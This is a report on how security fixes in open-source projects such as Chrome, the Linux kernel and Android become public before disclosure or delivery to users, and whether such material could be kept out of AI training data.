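# Undisclosed vulnerability information in public commits, patches and bug trackers, and whether it can be kept out of AI training data

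## What is pre-disclosure vulnerability information, and how does it become public?

Pre-disclosure vulnerability information is public material from which a reader could infer a security flaw in software before the software's makers disclose it. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Open-source projects commonly release this information because their developers publish the source code, the record of every change to it and most of their discussion of bugs. Strangers can therefore often see a fix before it reaches the computers that need it.

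*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) argued that committing security patches to public repositories before release significantly lengthens the time users are open to attack, and recommended that projects withhold the patches until they are ready to release them. More recently, companies training AI models have begun copying public code and text in bulk, which may include these patches and bug reports.

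### From private report to installed fix

Parcel, an invented example, is a library that unpacks messages that arrive over a network. On 2 March 2026 a researcher discovers that a malformed message can make Parcel overwrite its own memory. She writes privately to the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code, and attaches a proof of concept, which is code that shows the flaw is real but stops short of a full attack. On 4 March the maintainers confirm the flaw and agree with her on an embargo until 14 April, meaning that everyone who knows of the flaw will keep it private until then while the maintainers prepare a fix.

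An embargo of 41 days is not unusual. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists norms ranging from a maximum of 14 days on a private mailing list for Linux distributors to 45 days at CERT/CC, a coordination centre, and 90 days at Google. The rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are tighter. Its *Security bugs* document lets a reporter or an affected party hold back a finished fix for 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. A 2026 revision of the document tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public. Long embargoes are risky because an attacker may find the same flaw before users know they should protect themselves.

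The maintainers also ask for a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, from the common numbering system for disclosed flaws. An authorised issuer first reserves a number, typically when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record only once the flaw is disclosed (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Parcel's flaw therefore has a number from 4 March, but its record is not yet public.

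On 24 March a developer sends the fix to the project's public mailing list for review as a patch, a text that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add. Three days later a maintainer merges it into the public repository as a commit, a recorded change with an author, a date and a short message. The message is "Check length field in parser" and does not contain the word "security". Version 2.4.1, the first release to contain the fix, comes out on 8 April. On 14 April the maintainers disclose the flaw in an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. By 15 June more than half of all installations run the new version.

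| Date (2026) | Event | What opens or closes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Researcher reports the flaw privately | |
| 4 March | Maintainers agree to an embargo and obtain a CVE number | Embargo opens |
| 24 March | Developer posts the patch for public review | First public trace: pre-disclosure window and exposure window open |
| 27 March | Maintainer merges the fix | Patch gap opens |
| 8 April | Version 2.4.1 comes out | Patch gap closes after 12 days |
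| 14 April | Advisory and CVE record appear | Embargo closes after 41 days, pre-disclosure window after 21 |
| 15 June | Most users run a fixed version | Exposure window closes after 83 days |

The first public trace is the earliest public commit, patch, test, message or tracker entry from which someone could infer the flaw. The pre-disclosure window runs from that trace to disclosure, and the exposure window runs from the same trace until most users run a fixed version. The patch gap is the time between a fix landing in public source code and a release delivering it to users, as Ressler (2023) defines it for Google's Chrome browser in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, notes that many people instead use the term for the time between a release and its installation. Willis adds the term "upstream patch gap" for when one vendor has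 finished a fix but the next in the chain has yet to adopt it.

Parcel's maintainers could have cut the pre-disclosure window from three weeks to a few hours by strictly following a guide for maintainers from the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language. The guide advises writing the fix in a temporary private copy of the repository, then merging it, releasing it and publishing the advisory on the same day. Parcel took six days between release and advisory. The guide recommends minutes or hours, because anyone can compare the new release with the old one while users have no warning to upgrade. Following this advice would have shortened the exposure window less, because most of that window consists of people not installing the update.

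After disclosure, the flaw also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST builds on the CVE list. The NVD traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry. Because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST has prioritised the most important flaws since 15 April 2026 and lists the others without those details (NIST, 2026). Anyone using the database to identify which old commits were security fixes will therefore find less information in many entries.

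### Why a repair points to the flaw

Suppose that each message to Parcel begins with a number between 0 and 255, which gives the length of what follows, and that Parcel copies that many bytes into a space that holds 64. The whole repair is one line, marked here with a plus sign:

```
  n = length stated in the message
+ if n > 64: reject the message
  copy n bytes into a 64-byte space
```

The patch makes Parcel reject long messages, which reveals that Parcel used to accept them. The old code accepted all 256 possible lengths and the new code accepts 65, so the dangerous messages must be among the 191 lengths that the patch rules out. More generally, if the old version accepted a set of inputs *A* and the repaired version accepts a smaller set *B*, the harmful inputs are in *A* but not in *B*, and the patch shows the difference. Someone reading this patch has only one line to examine, while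 someone searching for the flaw without a hint has the whole program.

Still, developers often add length checks just to keep code tidy, and the patch does not show whether a stranger can send Parcel a message or whether the overwritten memory holds anything important.

A regression test can provide part of the answer. Developers keep this small program beside the code and rerun it after every change to make sure an old bug has not come back. Parcel's test would send a message with a stated length of, say, 200 and check that the library refuses it, so the test contains an input that used to trigger the flaw. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, which governs fixes to the Firefox browser, warns that tests frequently show the exact nature of the problem. Mozilla's *Security/Firefox/Security Bug Life Cycle* mentions documented and suspected cases of outsiders watching Firefox's commits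 to pick out security patches.

Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* lists other places where a flaw can leak, including commit messages, code comments, chat channels and mailing lists. Even naming a security approver in a commit message can reveal that the patch fixes a security flaw. The guidance used to tell developers to keep tests out of the public repository until after the release. It now says that AI tools have frequently made this precaution not worth the effort, and reserves it for flaws that are unusually hard to work out from the patch or to trigger. This is a judgement by people who handle such patches and is not based on a measurement, but it implies that they expect the patch alone to be enough, in many cases, for someone to work out the flaw and trigger it.

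The remaining place where this information appears is the issue tracker, where a project lists and discusses reported bugs. Projects usually restrict access to security entries. Mozilla hides everything in these entries except their numbers, and makes most of them public after about six months and a couple of releases.

### Three kinds of exposure

A fix may be public but not yet shipped, as Parcel's was for twelve days. This is common by design, because a project that wants to announce a flaw and its fix together has to write the fix first. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of security patches that enter open-source projects without public discussion, cites a large-scale investigation by Li and Paxson in which 70% of security patches entered the code before disclosure. The length of the gap depends on the project's release process, and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, has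 worked hard to shorten its gap.

A developer may also publish a fix without saying that it fixes a vulnerability. This is a silent security fix, even if an advisory follows later. Parcel's commit was a silent fix until 14 April. Others stay silent much longer. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) studied a sample chosen for slow cases and found six flaws that nobody reported until after a patch existed. These were disclosed an average of 756 days after the patch. The silence may not be deliberate, because a developer can fix what looks like an ordinary bug and never learn that it was dangerous.

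Users are most at risk when a flaw in their software is described in public before a fix exists. This happened with Chromium in May 2026. The *Chrome Security FAQ* sets out a policy of making security reports public after about 14 weeks, by which time the fix should have reached most users. According to devtake (2026), the project marked a flaw reported in 2022 as fixed on 12 February, and the tracker automatically published the report, including a proof of concept, on 20 May, although the flaw could still be exploited. Google made the report private again, but CSO Online (2026) reported that readers had already archived it and that copies remained easy to find.

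A flaw can be exposed in more than one way. In late April 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws in the Linux kernel, together nicknamed Dirty Frag, under an embargo that was to last until 12 May. As is usual for the kernel, developers repaired one of them in a public repository and withheld the security details, so the fix was both unshipped and silent. A security specialist outside the embargo remarked publicly that the commit resembled Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw disclosed shortly before. Another outsider, who uses the handle SiCk, then read the commit and built a proof of concept from it. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, dates the proof of concept's publication to 7 May, five days before the planned disclosure, and denies any contact with the people under embargo. "Anyone can read code commits," SiCk told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature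 Linux LPE disclosure*). The case shows that a silent fix can reveal a flaw, but not how often this happens, because most silent fixes never receive a public hint like the specialist's remark.

### Undisclosed and unfixed

Dirty Frag also shows why "undisclosed" and "unfixed" need to be distinguished, because its two flaws went through all four combinations of disclosed or undisclosed and fixed or unfixed in under two weeks. At first, neither flaw was fixed or disclosed. Then one had a public fix but was still undisclosed. Kim published early, on 7 May, which disclosed both flaws. One already had its fix in the source code. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported the next day that the other had no patch and only a reserved CVE number.

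Security workers call a flaw with no available fix a zero-day, and a flaw whose fix is public but not installed everywhere an N-day. Parcel's flaw became an N-day when its fix became public on 24 March, three weeks before anyone announced the flaw. Someone who reads commits can hope to find N-days like this before they are disclosed.

Public records do not distinguish these dates well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, looked for separate report, disclosure, patch and exploitation dates for 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. They could date disclosure for 98% of the flaws, a patch for 15.7%, and the original report to the vendor for none. In 365 cases, the first evidence of a patch followed disclosure, by a median of 13 days. That figure probably overstates the real wait, because for most libraries the earliest dated fix was a Linux distributor's package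 rather than the project's own release. These records also don't date the original public commit, so finding the start of a pre-disclosure window requires searching the repository.

### From public page to training corpus

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a large collection of text and code. The model's builders gather much of this with crawlers, programs that fetch a web page, store its contents and follow its links to other pages. Crawlers can collect issue threads, advisories and mailing-list archives this way. For code, builders often copy whole repositories from hosting sites or reuse archives that others have made. They then filter out junk and remove duplicates. In the next stage, called pretraining, they train the model to predict each fragment of text from the text before it. Builders can do all of this without knowing whether a document concerns an undisclosed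 flaw.

Some copies reveal more about a vulnerability than others. A snapshot of Parcel's files on 30 March would contain the repaired code and perhaps the test, but wouldn't show which line was new. A copy of the commit history would contain the patch, with its date and message. Restricting a tracker entry again, as Google did, doesn't remove it from copies that crawlers have already made.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing enters its training data, and the release lag is the time from then until users get the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, a lag of at least 129 days. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also gives a January 2026 cutoff for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Mosk dates its release to 16 April, a lag of at least 75 days.

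A model's training data can include information about a flaw that most users are still exposed to at the model's release only if the exposure window is longer than the lag between training cutoff and release. Parcel's window lasted 83 days. With a lag of 75 days, the cutoff would have to fall within eight days after the first public trace. With a lag of 129 days, no cutoff would be late enough for the model to be released before the window closed. The window is much longer for a flaw that stays undisclosed for two years after a silent fix, for one that nobody has fixed, and for any minority of users who never update.

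Builders of a training corpus could try to exclude such material when they collect data. They could run a security patch detector, a program that predicts whether a commit fixes a security flaw, and drop the commits it flags. Or they could impose a holding period, a fixed delay before newly published material may enter the corpus, which doesn't require identifying the material that reveals a flaw. Can either method keep undisclosed flaws out of training data? If so, would users be any safer, given that an attacker can read the same commit on the day it appears?

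## How long is a fix public before users receive it?

Google has published figures for Chrome's patch gap since 2019 and has shortened it several times. The gap is now a few days for some of Chrome's most serious flaws. Products that use another project's code can take months to deliver that project's fixes to their users.

### From the commit to the restart

A developer who fixes a flaw in Chrome first commits the fix to the main tree, the public copy of Chromium's source code where new work goes. Ordinary users instead run the Stable channel, which Google builds from a branch. A branch is a copy of the main tree that engineers make on a scheduled date and then test. Each branch becomes a numbered version, or milestone, such as Chrome 153.

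A Chrome fix that lands just after a release's branch date has to wait for the next release. According to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026), Chrome 153 was to branch on 17 August 2026 and reach Stable on 8 September, and Chrome 154 was to branch on 31 August and reach Stable on 22 September. A fix that landed on 16 August would reach Stable with Chrome 153 after 23 days, while one that landed on 18 August would have to wait for Chrome 154 and arrive after 35 days. Under the older four-week schedule, a fix that landed the day after a branch would have taken 56 days.

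Fixes for serious flaws take a shorter path because developers copy them from the main tree straight into the branch that users already run, which is called merging back, or backporting. According to Ressler's guidance for Chrome's developers, the developer first marks the bug as fixed, and an automated program then labels it for merging based on the flaw's severity and the versions it affects. The developer answers a questionnaire about whether the change could destabilise the browser, waits for approval and merges the fix. Ressler asks for each step to happen quickly, even if the flaw has been in the code for years, because publishing the fix makes the flaw much easier to exploit.

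Some of the delay is useful. Users of Chrome's early channels, Canary and Beta, receive the fix first, and Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) explains that they sometimes notice crashes or incompatibilities before the change reaches everyone else.

The merged fix then waits for the next Stable update. Chrome downloads that update in the background but applies it only when the user restarts the browser. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google says the work from triage to release takes one to two days. It warns that the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk of attack, but doesn't say how long that wait is. Since version 150, Chrome has restarted itself on Macs when an update is pending and no window is open. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace the browser's background processes one at a time while the user keeps working.

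### How Google shortened Chrome's gap

In early 2019 Google released a major version of Chrome every six weeks, with updates in between for critical problems. Exodus Intelligence, a vulnerability research company, demonstrated how an attacker could use the delay between a fix and its release. On 18 March 2019 Google's engineers fixed a flaw in V8, the component of Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages. V8 is an open-source project with its own repository, so the fix still had to pass into Chromium and through the test channels before reaching users.

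István Kurucsai of Exodus published a working exploit before the fix reached Stable, according to *Researcher publishes Google Chrome exploit*. The original post appears to date from 3 April, sixteen days after the fix, judging by its web address in G5 Cyber Security's *A window of opportunity*. Kurucsai called the details of such flaws "practically public" during this period. The exploit could run an attacker's code inside the browser, but the attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

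That September, Exodus repeated the demonstration with another flaw. *Security researchers expose another instance of Chrome patch gapping* added that few bugs are suitable for building an attack. Most public fixes would therefore not have given Kurucsai a usable exploit.

By then, Google was shipping more updates. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), a running newsletter from the browser's security team, records that the median patch gap fell from about 33 days in Chrome 76 to about 19 in Chrome 77 and 15 in Chrome 78. The Record's *Security researcher drops Chrome and Edge exploit on Twitter* describes the cut as a response to Exodus's research.

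Fifteen days still left enough time for an attack, as events in April 2021 showed. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, Bruno Keith and Niklas Baumstark won $100,000 by running malicious code inside Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser. Under the contest's rules, the Chrome security team received the details privately. Rajvardhan Agarwal, another researcher, then found the fix in V8's public commits and used it to recreate the exploit. Agarwal published the code on 12 April, and Google shipped the fix the next day.

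Microsoft followed on 14 April. The same day, someone using the handle frust published a proof of concept for a different V8 flaw that was also fixed in the source but not yet in browsers, according to The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* (2021). Neither exploit escaped the browser's sandbox. In Agarwal's case, the contest had kept the report confidential, but this didn't help once the fix was in a public repository.

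Google's later changes brought more frequent milestones as well as more frequent security updates.

| From | Release practice | Patch gap, where Google has published it |
|---|---|---|
| Before Chrome 77 | Milestone every six weeks, extra updates for critical flaws | Median about 33 days in Chrome 76 |
| Chrome 77, 2019 | Security update midway through each six-week cycle | Median about 19 days |
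| Chrome 78, 2019 | Security update every two weeks | Median 15 days |
| 2021 | Milestone every four weeks | |
| Chrome 116, August 2023 | Security update every week | 3.5 days shorter on average |
| July 2026 | Pilot of two security updates a week | |
| Chrome 153, 8 September 2026 | Milestone every two weeks | |

Google wrote in 2023 that the two-week updates began in 2020 and that the gap had averaged 35 days before then. The newsletters from 2019 are probably more reliable on the date, because the security team wrote them as the changes happened.

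The saving of 3.5 days comes from a shorter wait for the next update. If updates ship every *T* days and fixes become ready at random times, a fix waits *T*/2 days on average. That is 7 days with an update every two weeks and 3.5 with one every week. Two evenly spaced updates a week would cut the average to 1.75 days, so more frequent updates can't shorten the gap much further. When the whole gap was about 15 days and the average wait for an update about 7, the other 8 days or so must have gone on testing, approval and merging, which a faster schedule doesn't automatically shorten.

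Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 milestones combined, after it began using AI models to find flaws and draft repairs. Chrome 152 contained 327 security fixes, and Chrome 155, which followed a cycle half as long, contained 247, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* posts of 25 August and 6 October 2026. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) argue that shorter cycles make this many fixes easier to manage.

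One of the 247, CVE-2026-106347, shows how short the gap can now be. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, with help from the company's AI model Claude, reported this critical flaw on 30 September 2026. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The fix reached the Stable channel on 6 October. Google's notice gives no commit date, but if the fix followed the report, it was public for at most six days before release. The notice also said the update would roll out over "days/weeks", so many users would have received it later.

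Other flaws took much longer from report to release. The three other critical flaws in the October update took 8, 25 and 83 days, and the ten in the August update took between 47 and 151 days. These periods include the time developers spent writing the fix, before anything was public, so they are upper limits on the patch gap. Still, they suggest that Google's figure of one to two days from triage to release describes a good case.

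Google may keep the bug reports private until most users have the update. It keeps them private for longer if the flaw is in a library that other projects use and haven't yet fixed. But the notice for each update links to a public log of every change since the previous version, so the fix is visible even while the bug report is private.

### When another product has to adopt the fix

Google's schedule covers only Chrome. Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi also use Chromium's code, and each company decides when to import and ship a fix. Google warned in 2023 that these browsers had "varying patch gaps". Edge was one day behind Chrome in the Pwn2Own case. Microsoft and Brave are now speeding up their releases too, as is Mozilla for Firefox, which has its own code. Google also offers a slower option called Extended Stable, with a new milestone every eight weeks, for businesses and for companies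 that build Chromium into their products. Mason and Ravichandran call the two-week version the most secure choice and recommend it for most business users.

Desktop applications add more steps. The Electron framework, for example, packages a copy of Chromium inside each application built with it. A Chromium fix has to reach Electron, then the application's developers have to rebuild with the new version, and then users have to install the update. Someone whose browser is up to date may still have several older copies of Chromium on the same computer.

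The consequences can be worse in these products because some run Chromium without its sandbox. Agarwal pointed out that the 2021 exploit, which could not escape the sandbox of a normal browser on its own, was dangerous for online services that run Chromium in the background with the sandbox turned off. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises developers whose products include V8 to take a new version every week rather than pick out individual fixes, because V8 has security bugs so often.

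Chrome for iOS uses WebKit, the open-source browser engine behind Apple's Safari, so Google depends on Apple to fix vulnerabilities in the engine. Google can sometimes reduce the danger by changing Chrome, but users receive most WebKit fixes by updating iOS.

Chrome's users also wait for fixes to the roughly 1,700 outside components it ships with. When a component's developers publish a fix, Chrome's users remain exposed until Google imports it. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. Shortening the path from Chromium's main tree to Stable doesn't reduce it. In 2026 Google told the people responsible for these components to adopt a managed update process, and it is building a tool for those whose components don't fit the existing one.

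Linux distributions, which package the kernel and thousands of other programs into complete systems, face the same problem on a larger scale. Each has to import a fix, often adapt it to an older version of the program, and then rebuild and test the package. For flaws under embargo, distributors can do some of this work before disclosure because they learn of the flaw through a private mailing list. They get no warning of a silent fix, so they have to recognise its importance themselves or wait for an advisory.

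Android fixes pass through one of the longest chains before reaching users. A fix usually starts in the main Linux kernel, then moves to Linux's long-term versions, Google's Android kernels, the manufacturer's firmware, and finally the phone. Fixes to hardware-specific drivers take a separate path because manufacturers package those drivers in their own modules.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured two stages of a fix's path to users. The first was from the main Linux kernel to Google's monthly Android kernel branches, with each combination of a flaw and a branch counted as one case. The median delay was 21.5 days in the 201 cases where the fix had arrived, and at least 71.4 days when they included the cases where it had not. The lower figure understates the delay because it leaves out the slowest cases, which are still unfinished. Any study that measures only fixes that have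 arrived has the same problem.

They then followed the fixes for 17 flaws that AI agents had exploited from an ordinary Android app. During the study, fixes arrived for only eight combinations of flaw and phone model, all on Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, and took a median of 181 days. The sample is very small, and Shehada and Qian chose the flaws because they were exploitable, but their other results also suggest that fixes reach users late. On the day of release, 64.1% of the Pixel firmware images they examined contained at least one of the studied flaws whose CVE record was already public. Google's monthly Android security bulletins mentioned only three of the 17 flaws. This suggests that Google had not recognised which commits Android users needed for their security, out of the more than 200 that the main Linux kernel receives each day.

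A delay of 181 days is also longer than the release lags of 75 and 129 days calculated earlier for two AI models. Suppose a model's training data includes a kernel fix published the day before the data closes, and the model comes out 129 days after the data closes. Phones that wait 181 days for the fix would remain vulnerable for 51 days after the model's release. A Chrome user who received CVE-2026-106347's fix within a week would have it months before the same model came out.

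*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), a study of Android, found a mean of 61.8 days between the last commit that repaired a flaw and the release of the patch. For some fixes the gap exceeded 600 days. The study also compared public disclosure dates with patch dates for 758 flaws, and 639 of them became public on the day of the patch. For most of these flaws, the commit could therefore have been readable for weeks while the vulnerability databases contained nothing about the flaw.

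### Short medians and long tails

Smaller projects often release fixes faster than Google does. *Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams, 2021) studied 2,001 advisories from seven package ecosystems, the public collections from which programmers download ready-made libraries. The median time from a fix to the first release containing it was under four days, shorter than any median Google has published for Chrome. One likely reason is that a small library's maintainer can publish a new version at any time, without test channels or a fixed schedule.

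Advisories took longer to appear. In a larger set of 3,655 advisories, the median delay between the release and an entry in the NVD or the database of Snyk, a security company, was 25 days. This can't be reliably added to the four days, because the two medians come from different sets of flaws. The 25 days also overstate how long the flaws remained undisclosed, since 61.5% of the releases came with notes that documented the fix. But many developers rely on tools that use these databases to alert them to vulnerable libraries, and they may not know that they need the update unless they also read release notes.

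*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes projects that publish an advisory and a fixed release together from projects that release the fix first and obtain a CVE number later, often after months. Based on four recent flaws, it places gVisor, Google's software for isolating untrusted programs, in the second group. Users who installed every gVisor update would have had the fix before the CVE existed, but those who updated only in response to a CVE would have stayed exposed for those months while the fix was public.

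In the 2017 study mentioned earlier, which Imtiaz and colleagues summarise, Li and Paxson dated commits rather than releases and noted that a project's release schedule could keep users waiting longer. Li and Paxson found that a typical security fix changes seven lines of code, while Imtiaz and colleagues found that the typical release containing one changes 134. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that anyone comparing two releases has to find the fix among many unrelated changes.

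The slowest fixes take far longer than these medians, in some cases because the code was copied from another project. *BlockScope* (2022) traced one security fix from Bitcoin to Qtum, a cryptocurrency project that uses code from Bitcoin. Qtum released the fix on 22 February 2020, 197 days after Bitcoin's developers had committed it. The flaw received its CVE number, CVE-2021-3401, only the following year, so anyone relying on CVE records would not have learned of it during the delay. The six silently fixed flaws described earlier became public an average of 756 days after the patch.

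If someone assembling training data held every fix back for the median delay, about half the fixes would still enter the data before reaching users. Half the library fixes in Imtiaz and colleagues' sample appeared in a release within four days, but the Qtum fix took 197 days. Both figures cover only the time until release, and users still have to install the release after that.

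## Why are some flaws fixed silently, and does silence protect users?

Some fixes reach users slowly because nobody has told them that the fixes matter. Developers omit this information for several reasons, and not always to hide something.

### Why a fix arrives without a warning

Parcel's maintainers wrote a bland commit message because they had promised to keep the flaw private until 14 April. The Linux kernel's security team similarly promises not to publish the original report, any exploit, the CVE information or the reporter's name alongside a fix unless the reporter agrees. The fix still goes into a public repository, so a team that follows these rules produces silent fixes by design.

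Other developers don't think security bugs deserve special treatment. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its code, wrote in a May 2026 message that "bugs are bugs" and that keeping them out of public view only makes them harder to deal with (Tarreau, 2026, replies to this message in *Documentation*). On this view, a commit message should explain what was wrong with the code and how the change fixes it, but doesn't need to say whether an attacker could have used the mistake.

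Developers may also not realise that they have fixed a vulnerability. The Linux kernel runs underneath every other program on a computer, so almost any bug in it might help an attacker. According to the kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, the risk is often not evident when a developer fixes the bug.

Some maintainers know or suspect that a bug was dangerous but don't file an advisory. *Spotting silent patches in OSS with binary static analysis*, a blog post by the security company ONEKEY, describes maintainers who fix a memory error and "go on with their day", and argues that nobody should expect them to do the paperwork. The kernel's security team doesn't require CVE numbers either, because requesting one can delay the repair. Maintainers who do file may have to wait. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, made more than 6,000 decisions a month about advisories between March and May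 2026, but still received more reports and requests than it could review, according to Saini's *Security and Vendor response*.

How long a flaw stays undisclosed depends on why it was fixed silently. An embargo has an end date, and an advisory normally follows. If the developer fixed the flaw without recognising it, it stays undisclosed until someone else recognises it.

### How common are fixes without an advisory?

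*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) cites an earlier study for the claim that maintainers silently fix more than 50% of open-source vulnerabilities. That figure includes flaws that entered the official databases very late as well as those that never did, so the share that never received an advisory is probably smaller.

A team that presented at BSidesSF (2025), a security conference in San Francisco, searched directly for unreported fixes. It used two language models to monitor the changelogs of popular open-source projects, which list what changed in each version, and security engineers checked the results. The team found more than 600 vulnerabilities, most of which had never been reported, and rated a quarter of them high or critical. The presenters were commercial researchers, who had an interest in showing that the official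 databases miss a great deal. Their result also doesn't give the rate of unreported fixes, because it doesn't show how many security fixes in the same changelogs did have an advisory. The method also misses any fix that the changelogs don't mention.

Studies that start from advisories leave out every flaw that never got one. Simion, van der Horst and colleagues note in *Beyond CVEs* that existing tools and research focus largely on flaws with CVE numbers. Nobody can count silent fixes that have gone unrecognised, so the true number of silent fixes is probably higher than any tally.

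The kernel's developers now publish a great many CVE records, but only after the fix. A team reviews the changes that go into stable releases and assigns a CVE number to any fix that might affect security. The team is deliberately overcautious because a bug's danger is often not evident when a developer fixes it. The original commit can still make no mention of security, since the team normally assigns the number only once the fix is in a stable version.

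Hundreds of CVE numbers can be nearly as hard to use as none. *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) quotes Jan Schaumann, who argued in July 2026 that the "onslaught" had made it infeasible to prioritise individual kernel changes. A user who installs every update doesn't need to prioritise, but a list of hundreds is little help to someone who has to choose a few fixes for an older system.

### What projects tell their developers to withhold

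Projects differ in where they prepare a fix and in what they keep private once the fix is public.

| Project or guide | Where developers prepare the fix | What stays private after the fix is public |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, flaw found with AI | Public mailing lists | Report, reproducer and exploit details |
| Linux kernel, other serious flaw | Private discussion with maintainers | Report, exploits and CVE information, unless the reporter agrees to publish them |
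| Chromium | Public main tree | Bug report, usually for about 14 weeks |
| Mozilla | Public repository, after a security approval | Tracker entry, usually for about six months, and some tests |
| PHP Foundation's guide | Private copy of the repository | Nothing, because the advisory comes out the same day |

Chromium advises its developers against disguising security commits. Google keeps the bug report private and otherwise relies on delivering the fix quickly. At Mozilla, a developer also needs approval before adding the patch for a serious flaw to the public code, so the approver can ask for a delay if the patch would reveal too much too long before a release.

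The PHP Foundation's guide suits a small library better than a browser. A few maintainers can write, merge and release a seven-line fix in an afternoon, but a project with thousands of contributors and several test channels would have to keep much more of its work private for much longer.

Most bugs that people report to the Linux kernel's security team do not qualify for private handling. The team reserves its list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users on correctly configured systems. It asks people who are unsure to report privately, because it would rather read a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*.

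### The kernel's rules for flaws found with AI

On 29 November 2026 Torvalds merged a revision of the kernel's guide to reporting security bugs, as Goodtech's *Linux 7.4* reported. Some coverage, including Antipov's *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (2026), described the rule that developers treat flaws found with AI as public alongside a much older rule that lets them delay fixes for undisclosed flaws by seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases.

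An earlier version of the Linux kernel's guide set a default of about seven days between a report and the release of the fix. By 2018 the team was offering to hold a fix for up to five business days after the report. In November of that year, Kroah-Hartman (2018) circulated a change in *Documentation/security-bugs*, written by Will Deacon of the chip designer Arm, that introduced the present limits of seven and fourteen calendar days. The period now starts when a robust fix exists, so time spent writing the fix doesn't count.

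Deacon explained that Linux distributors and cloud companies had found five business days too short. A cloud company installs a kernel fix on a few machines first and watches for problems before it updates the rest. Rushing makes it more likely to break its customers' systems. The short limit commonly led companies to fix flaws among themselves without involving the security team, and the official kernel sometimes went without the repair for long periods. The limit was meant to reduce secrecy, but it increased it. In *Documentation/security-bugs*, Deacon and Molnar also denied an accusation that the team rejected embargoes altogether, because they feared the accusation would discourage people from reporting flaws.

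The rule about AI dates from May 2026. Willy Tarreau, a member of the security team, had drafted a definition of a security bug to reduce unsuitable reports. On 6 May Torvalds replied that the team should go further and treat anything found with ordinary AI tools as public, because others could find the same bug with the same tools.

Tarreau largely agreed. The team had recently received up to three reports of the same flaw within two days. But he called the claim "only 99.9% true" because a researcher's skill with the tools matters, and luck even more. He wanted an exception for people who were confident that nobody else had repeated their work. Another developer suggested in the *Documentation* thread that publicly demonstrating a crash was acceptable but publishing a full exploit was not.

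The new text kept neither suggestion. It acknowledged that reporters might have good reasons to think a flaw was still secret, but told them to treat it as public anyway and not to share a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the bug). Jonathan Corbet accepted the change into the kernel's documentation on 12 May, according to replies to Tarreau's patch series.

Further edits over the next six months left the guide inconsistent. One version said both that the report would go to a public list and that only maintainers should receive it. The November revision settled this. A reporter now sends the fix and a description to the public lists, leaves any explanation of how to exploit the flaw out of the commit message, and sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers. Reproducers now stay off the public lists for any bug that could affect security, whether or not AI helped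 to find it. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), the revision consists of 14 patches, and the largest only reorders paragraphs.

Kernel developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately, so the rule about AI removes the option of a seven-day delay for flaws found with AI. The option remains for flaws that people find without AI, which may be a shrinking share. Antipov reports that in early November OpenAI presented an experiment in which AI found 948 kernel flaws that could give a local user extra privileges.

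The security team's case for the rule rests on the reports it receives. These show that researchers often find the same flaws, but not how often attackers find them too. Whether a delay helps users depends on that, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a flaw causes harm at a daily rate *a* while the fix is private, from attackers who found it on their own, and at a higher rate *b* once the fix is public. If developers publish at once and users take *g* days to install the fix, the total harm is *b* × *g*. If developers hold the fix for *d* days so that distributors can prepare, and users then take only *h* days, the total is *a* × *d* + *b* × *h*. The delay is worthwhile if

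*a* × *d* < *b* × (*g* − *h*)

If a seven-day delay gets the fix to users three days sooner after publication, it reduces harm only when *a* is less than three-sevenths (about 43%) of *b*. If attackers use the same AI tools as researchers, *a* moves closer to *b* and the delay becomes harder to justify. The delay also has no benefit if nobody uses it to prepare, which fits the kernel's rule that a delay is valid only for testing and coordinating large updates.

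### When missing discussion gives a fix away

Kernel developers normally send a patch to a public mailing list for comments before a maintainer merges it. A fix that they prepare in private can appear in the repository without this discussion. Ralf Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *The Sound of Silence* that the missing discussion can help identify such fixes.

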